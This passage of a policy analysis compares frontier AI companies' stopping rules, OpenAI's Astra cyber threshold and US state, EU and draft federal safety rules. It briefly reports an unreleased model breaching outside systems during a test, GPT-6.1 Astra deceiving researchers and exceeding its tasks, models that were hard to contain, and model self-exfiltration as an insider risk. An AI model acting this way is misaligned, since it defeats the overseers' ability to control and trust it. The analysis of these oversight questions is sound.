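These four companies all published frameworks in 2025, and their stopping rules differed a good deal.

Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, until its safeguards were adequate. Amazon's rule barred deploying models above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Both are floor standards, and each company assesses its own compliance.

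Meta said it would stop developing a model in its top risk tier, but a model belonged there only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic attack. A model would therefore not qualify if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. Readers could easily miss this dependence on other companies because it is part of the tier's definition, not a separate exception. xAI moved furthest from the Seoul commitments by removing its specific capability thresholds after it had released a model that exceeded some of them.

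### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's halt clause was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026. In July, one of the company's unreleased models got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in another model, Astra.

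Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its safeguards, citing both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring alone added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs.

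On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model the same month.

The written threshold had some effect. OpenAI had named the capability in advance, tested for it, and published a result that was bad for business. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still rewriting the framework after the warning signs had appeared. OpenAI was therefore deciding what a Critical model needed when that model was almost ready to sell. A pause that ends when the company chooses a standard also gives it a reason to choose quickly.

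### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

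The 2025 framework contains no fixed threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra could have automatically failed. It treats deception as a reason to doubt a safeguard, not as one of its three tracked dangers. For a sufficiently capable model, OpenAI may need to show that the model will not cause severe harm by itself, and one way to do so is to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. OpenAI chooses the measure and the pass mark for each safeguard. The framework made the question of deception hard to avoid, but OpenAI answered it with a judgment made at the time.

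That judgment was strict. OpenAI gave up a better product while it was releasing models every few weeks, and nothing in the reports suggests that it lowered its standard in response to competitors. A company with discretion can evidently be cautious. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether a successor passed because it was safer or because OpenAI had changed the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

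On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now and offers its initial guidelines as "best practices" that reflect what OpenAI has learned so far. A safety case argues that risk is low enough, which is a floor standard, but the guidelines would have developers make that argument largely by describing the best methods OpenAI currently knows.

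OpenAI gave a fuller account on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, because the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computers alone could not contain a highly capable model. OpenAI changed the floor in response to new evidence about the danger, and did not need a rival to adopt the measure first.

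Later that month, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on successive capability limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, which is close to Anthropic's reason for rewriting its policy in February. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check.

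### Anthropic stops releasing new models

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

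Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause does not apply to training. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants it to slow down.

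This decision is hard to match to a clause in Anthropic's policy. The policy promises a delay in two situations, and in both the delay covers development as well as deployment, as far as each is necessary. A pause on general release alone looks more like the caution that Anthropic left to its own discretion in all other cases. Techkoll cites a *Financial Times* report, published before the pause, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the promised delays could apply, but Anthropic would still have to judge whether it was clearly ahead of its rivals and how careful they were.

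The doubts Axios described have no formal weight in that judgment. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the argument about rivals plays a major role. Staff can comment on risk reports, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy, which Anthropic must investigate. But an employee who believes a model is too dangerous to release hasn't necessarily found a breach, because the policy may allow the release in a close race.

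## What enacted laws and the EU code require

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes under state law. New York will gain a similar power on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will a year later. These laws make some of a company's promises binding but don't set a standard for how good those promises must be. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to reduce risks, but a company that signs the EU's code of practice still defines acceptable risk for itself.

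### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

California's first attempt was closer to a floor standard. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

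SB 1047's final text required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such risks, and listed factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether they had. These included the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. No factor was conclusive, so industry practice was evidence but not the final test, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. The bill was not a pure floor, because a developer's protocol would have looked better by comparison if every other company had halved its safety spending.

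Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a training run that used $500 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $50 million and $150 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted rules based on more evidence. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, and his objections did not single out the duty of reasonable care. But the expert group he then appointed emphasised transparency, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed its advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to move away from direct mandates and pursue similar goals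 through disclosure. Lawmakers weakened it further to satisfy opponents, and by September 2025 they had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

### Three state laws with a common core

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
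| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

As of early December 2026, only California's framework duty is in force, and Congress could still override all three laws. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have over $500 million in annual revenue. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the fines in the table.

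All three laws define a harm, which is the first step towards a floor standard. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, use the same definition. None of the three laws limits how likely such an incident may be or specifies how well safeguards must work.

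Each law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. According to California's legislative analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Best practice is one of the ten topics. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could arguably comply by describing how it reviews published guidance, even if it adopts little of that guidance. A court might require more, since the wording seems to assume that the developer will incorporate something. Either way, "industry-consensus" is a weak benchmark, because a practice that one leading company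 rejects may not count as a consensus. California and Illinois also encourage, but explicitly do not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practices in their disclosures about each model.

These laws do turn one best practice, publishing a framework, into a legal duty. California and New York both note in their legislative findings that the major developers had already made this an industry best practice, but that not all developers were disclosing enough. The laws require the laggards to publish too, roughly as a best-practice standard for safeguards would require them to adopt the safeguards that leading developers already use.

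Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises 1,000 attempts to break its model's safeguards and makes 900, while another promises 100 and makes all of them. The state can fine the first developer but not the second, even though the first tested nine times as much. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their most ambitious commitments out of the documents they write for regulators, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep such commitments separate from those documents.

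A developer can also weaken its framework, since none of the three laws forbids it. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### How New York lost its release ban

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the final one in June 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers, signed the act in December, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley.

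The amendment repealed the act's central article before it took effect and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. The new article does not ban releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, and its fines are lower, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes. The legislature still says in its findings, which create no duty, that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

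The new article prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This is a little like a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. Illinois has copied this requirement, which takes effect there on January 1, 2027.

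New York's law is stronger than California's in two modest ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, read this as requiring more detailed frameworks. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and add reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably make developers publish how often their safeguards fail. A rule setting a maximum failure rate would be much harder to defend in court, because the law doesn't mention an acceptable level of risk.

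### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits in an AI law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

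Under the Illinois law, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and disclosure requirements, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The law requires what ARI calls compliance assurance, but not a judgement of whether the framework is adequate. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law does not hold the developer's safeguards to an outside standard.

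### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes four duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They must test each model to identify and reduce *systemic risks*, assess and reduce those risks more generally, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Because these duties are in the Act itself, a company cannot reduce them by writing a less demanding framework.

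Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to explain how to meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter is the part relevant here. The Commission, the EU's executive, describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance, but following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act.

#### State of the art

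The code defines *best practice* as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. *State of the art* means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Signatories promise that their framework will be state of the art, and that their methods for testing models, estimating risks and drawing out a model's full abilities will be at least that advanced. The recitals allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

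These clauses are a very demanding kind of best-practice standard, because they can tighten as soon as a university laboratory demonstrates a better test. They also leave much open to dispute. METR wrote an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the chapter, and warned that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art.

The code sets a different standard for safeguards, which must be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for controlling the risk, whether they use best practice, the state of the art or something newer. They must also be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaks. In the earlier example of eight developers, even state-of-the-art safeguards let through five times as many attacks as the floor allowed. A signatory in that position could not defend its safeguards as the best in the world. If its own criteria for acceptable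 risk were strict enough to reveal the problem, it would have to invent better safeguards or hold the model back.

#### Acceptable risk

A signatory sets those criteria itself, in four steps:

1. For each of four dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control), it defines measurable tiers of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
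2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk really is acceptable.
3. It adds a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed something, or people get around the safeguards.
4. It applies the criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if both are acceptable.

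If a risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment before proceeding.

These clauses create a floor standard but let the company choose its level, as the Seoul commitments do. They also make the company defend its choice to a regulator, which the Seoul commitments do not. The company must send its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, within five business days of approving it. Before each release, the company must also send the office a report that justifies its decision in detail and describes what would make the justification fail.

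The measures on acceptable risk make no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. A company could try to write one into its criteria, similar to the clause in OpenAI's framework, but it would have to explain why the risk would still be acceptable under that exception.

Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. The review must assess whether they have followed the framework and whether it is adequate for the models they expect to have over the next 12 months. The state laws require only that a developer review its framework yearly and update it "as appropriate".

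#### Security against a named attacker

The code comes closest to a fixed floor in its rules on model theft. A signatory must protect its models against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and major hacking infrastructure already in place, but no access to the company. This resembles the earlier made-up rule about defeating a well-funded criminal gang, but it specifies the attackers' number and budget. Signatories must also guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems.

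The code lists specific measures, such as encryption and background checks, but a company can substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead. The floor therefore depends on what other companies release. Given how quickly open-weight models catch up, a model could become exempt within months of its release. It is also unclear whether a closed model is exempt if it is weaker than an open one in general but better at, say, biology.

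#### The easier route for similar models

The code reduces some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. The company first needs a *safe reference model*, which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows it well. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
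- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular danger if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. The company can skip outside evaluation of that danger and need not give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. It might also be exempt from publishing a summary of its report on the model.

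This saves a lot of repeated work on minor updates, but it has two weaknesses. First, a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody has formally found its risks acceptable. Second, small increases can accumulate, because a company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. If each model scores 2% higher than the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the tenth successor scores about 22% higher than the original, although no single comparison showed a significant change. The company must still assess each model itself, which should reveal the drift if its thresholds are well chosen, but outside evaluators might not examine any of the ten.

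### Who has signed, and who enforces

Kodama and Chen report that, as of January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter and Meta had declined. Signing is supposed to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices".

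Meta still has to obey the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the code can expect more requests for information and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. One way is to compare its own measures with the code's, so the code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

Signatories were expected to follow the code from August 2025, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to fix a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

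### A weak framework, followed faithfully

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue promises to attack its model's biology safeguards 100 times before each release, and to release the model if no more than ten attacks succeed. Eight succeed, so the company publishes the result accurately and releases the model. If people then make 1,000 similar attempts to get help with a weapon, about 80 will probably work.

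California's attorney general could do very little. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, which the developer earns in about 26 minutes, for failing to publish a compliant document, making misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or breaking the framework. The developer has done none of these. If it had also advertised the safeguards as highly reliable, the attorney general might sue over that claim.

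An employee whose job is to manage such risks could report the danger to the attorney general, and SB 53 would protect her from retaliation even if the company had broken no rule. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the company posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. The attorney general could pass her warning to the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 gives no state official the power to order a stronger framework or stop the release.

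From January, New York's attorney general will be in much the same position. The state's new office could make the company publish more about its tests, and could use its annual reports, which begin in 2028, to recommend changes to the law.

In Illinois in 2028, an auditor would confirm that the company had made its 100 attempts and applied its own limit. The auditor might criticise the company's internal controls, but would not have to say whether ten successful attacks are too many. Readers could mistake a clean audit for evidence that the model is safe.

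All three states leave other legal duties in place, so victims of an attack could still sue for negligence. A court might then find, using Judge Hand's formula, that the company had neglected a cheap safeguard against an enormous loss, but that finding would come only after the attack.

The European Commission could act earlier. If the developer had signed the code, the AI Office would already have the developer's framework and could ask for more samples from its tests. The Commission could argue that 100 attempts fall short of state-of-the-art testing, that a 10% limit does not keep the risk acceptable, or that safeguards that fail 8% of the time are not sufficiently robust. It could order the company to improve the safeguards or withdraw the model from the EU, and fine it up to $600 million. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had followed its own framework, because the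 Act itself requires it to reduce the risk.

The Commission would still have to prove its case. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum success rate for attacks, so the most persuasive evidence would probably be that other companies do much better. A company whose safeguards fail 8% of the time would struggle to defend that rate if a rival's fail only 1% of the time. If every company's safeguards fail 8% of the time, the Commission would have the much harder task of showing that this is too often, given the likely attackers and the likely harm.

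## What draft US federal bills would require

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, defines how much risk is acceptable, which neither the EU's AI Act nor its code does. Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed it, so a more valuable model would be allowed to be more dangerous.

Congress has not passed this bill or any competing bill. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

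### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft would have required developers with over $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed verifier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. The verifier would have checked whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

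For three years, the draft would also have overridden every state law specifically aimed at the development of AI models, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of the preemption (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

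Obernolte introduced the revised bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill overrides state law on fewer subjects than the draft did, but drops the three-year limit. It also adds a power to stop a model in an emergency. This time, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a press release that Capitol Releases reproduced.

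### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would sort developers into three tiers, and those in each tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
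| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a yearly compliance auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Because the FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI, it would cover companies that state laws miss. A start-up that earned $100 million a year and had spent $3 billion on AI would need a framework under the Act, while California's requirement begins at $500 million in annual revenue. But no verifier would judge whether the start-up's safeguards were adequate, because that check is reserved for the richest companies. This leaves a large gap if the least careful developer is the most likely to cause a disaster.

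The bill defines *catastrophic risk* much as the state laws do, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Ten separate cyberattacks that each destroyed $300 million of property would cause $3 billion in damage without reaching the threshold, unless a court treated them as one incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

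### Minimum requirements and best practices

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations setting "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks. The requirements would cover every topic the bill says a framework must address, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the decision to release a model.

The bill doesn't specify how demanding the requirements should be. The Under Secretary could require each framework to name a threshold for each danger, which would regulate only the document's contents. She could instead require each framework to forbid releasing a model until expert attackers had tried for three months to get weapons help from it and failed. Because developers must follow their frameworks, that would be a floor standard. She could also require companies to match the average of the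 best five, which would be a best-practice standard. A company could challenge either of these stricter requirements in court by arguing that Congress had authorised rules about frameworks, not limits on risk.

The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. But the section of the bill that creates the framework duty, and sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking it, doesn't mention those requirements. A judge would probably still treat the regulations as binding, but adding one sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

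The best-practice clause is also weaker than its description in the summary. According to the summary, frameworks must incorporate widely accepted best practices, but the bill requires a framework to include "information relating to how" the developer incorporates them. This leaves much the same loophole as California's clause. The federal benchmark is slightly better, though, because one company that rejects a practice could prevent an "industry-consensus" more easily than stop the practice from being "widely-accepted".

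### Weighing benefits against risks

The bill's verifiers must judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means safeguards good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They must consider the probability and size of both.

Suppose two models could each cause a $100 billion disaster, and all the figures below cover the whole time each model is in use:

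| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance of the disaster | 5% | 3% |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Result | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Chance at which benefit and loss would be equal | 10% | 2% |

Model B fails although it is less dangerous than Model A. A model passes when *pD* < *B*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *D* is the damage and *B* is the benefit. The probability must therefore stay below *B*/*D*, a limit that rises in proportion to the benefit. Model A's developer could let the probability of disaster grow from 5% to 9% and still pass.

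This limit is a cost-benefit test. It is not a fixed floor, because it differs between models and depends on how much people gain from each one. Nor is it a best-practice standard, because nobody has to compare the developer's safeguards with anyone else's. Britain's safety regulator warned in 2001 that cost-benefit tests set no upper limit on risk.

Competitors can still affect the result by reducing the benefits a model adds. If a rival sells a model almost as good as Model A, customers might gain only $1 billion more from also having Model A. If only that added benefit counts, Model A fails because its expected loss is $5 billion. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds. It also doesn't specify who must receive the benefits, so the developer's profits could offset danger to other people.

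#### Cheap safeguards and certain disasters

The FRONTIER Act's test weighs a model's total benefits against its total risks, so a valuable model can pass without an obviously worthwhile safeguard. Suppose Model A's developer could spend $100 million to cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $4 billion. Judge Hand's negligence formula would require the developer to buy the safeguard, and so would the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not, because Model A already passes without it.

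If analysts valued each life at $10 million, a smaller catastrophe, such as an attack that killed 60 people, would count as a $600 million loss. Model A's $10 billion benefit would outweigh that loss even if the attack were certain. Few verifiers would approve such a model, but they could not refuse it based on the definition alone.

Another problem is that risks add up across developers. If ten companies each released a model like Model A, all ten models would pass, but there would be a 40% chance of at least one $100 billion disaster, assuming the risks were independent.

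One advantage of the definition is that it allows for models that can be worth some danger, such as those that help doctors or repair software flaws, whereas banning every foreseeable risk might ban every frontier model. It also becomes strict when the possible damage is enormous. If Model A could cause a $10 trillion disaster, its developer would have to keep the probability below 1 in 1,000. But applying the definition depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. If the real chance of the $100 billion disaster were 15% instead of 5%, Model A would fail by $5 billion, and an error of that size in the estimate would not be surprising.

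Congress could keep the comparison of risks and benefits but add a fixed limit on risk, as American nuclear law does with its "adequate protection" standard. A model that exceeded the limit would be unacceptable regardless of its benefits, and verifiers would weigh benefits against risks only for models below the limit.

### What happens after a bad report

A verifier would need a licence from the Under Secretary, who would first have to find every part of the verifier's plan for assessing developers adequate. Assessments would have to cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as the models it sells. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time.

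The developer chooses its verifier, which could push verifiers to be lenient. But the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fall short of the acceptable level. A verifier can avoid this by showing that it found the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and was ignored, which gives it a good reason to be candid. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune from liability for losses from catastrophic risks unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

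If a verifier finds that a model's risks outweigh its benefits and recommends new safeguards, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer must send the government a summary and publish a redacted copy.

If the developer does all this on time but refuses to add the safeguards, the bill does not clearly provide a penalty. It lists breaches that can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, such as failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misrepresenting its findings, but falling below the acceptable level is not among them. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action" and might use them to order a fix, but breaking those rules isn't listed either. Bad publicity would often be enough to make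 a company act. A company that could withstand it might keep operating unless the danger became imminent, in which case the verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Verification might also start late, because very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. The duty would never begin if no applicant had adequate methods. If writing the licensing rules took the full 180 days, it would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law.

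### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a floor standard because the Secretary would have to consider the harm the model could cause, but would not have to weigh its benefits or compare its developer with others. The floor is imprecise because the bill doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to count as a "material" risk.

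It also defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the disaster could be years away. Model A has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, which most people would consider material, so the Secretary could suspend it even if a verifier had just found it acceptable. A court might avoid this result by giving "imminent" its ordinary meaning, which would require the disaster itself to be close.

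Developers could not easily defend themselves by pointing to a careless rival. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information only if it can be found from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company could not excuse its model's advice on pathogens by showing that an open-weight model gives the same advice. Another clause creates some doubt because it covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", without ruling out other models as public sources. If Congress wants this floor to hold regardless of what competitors release, it should limit public sources to those "other than a foundation model" in both places.

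An order would work like this:

1. The Secretary can issue a *provisional order* after a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a *final order* with written findings, which lasts 90 days.
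4. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the current facts.

A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs.

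The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from improvised orders. It also means that if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal agency could act on that ground.

### What the states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. A state might argue that duties it had already imposed were not "new", so the sponsors should drop or define the word.

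This preemption applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to publish its tests for bioweapons risk, even though the federal duties would not apply to that developer.

The clause might not stop a state from setting a floor. California could arguably pass another ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, like the one in its vetoed SB 1047, because such a ban would not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The state could not require a licence before release, because the bill expressly covers any approval that a state makes a condition of releasing a model. Developers could also challenge the ban by citing another clause, which preserves state rules on the use of AI only if those rules put no substantive obligations on developers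 over training or release. But that clause describes what states may keep and doesn't itself forbid anything. The sponsors may not have intended to block state reporting rules while allowing state bans.

General laws that do not target AI developers would remain in force, so victims of a disaster could still sue a developer for ordinary negligence. State rules on child safety and on how state governments buy and use AI would too.

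### The November revision

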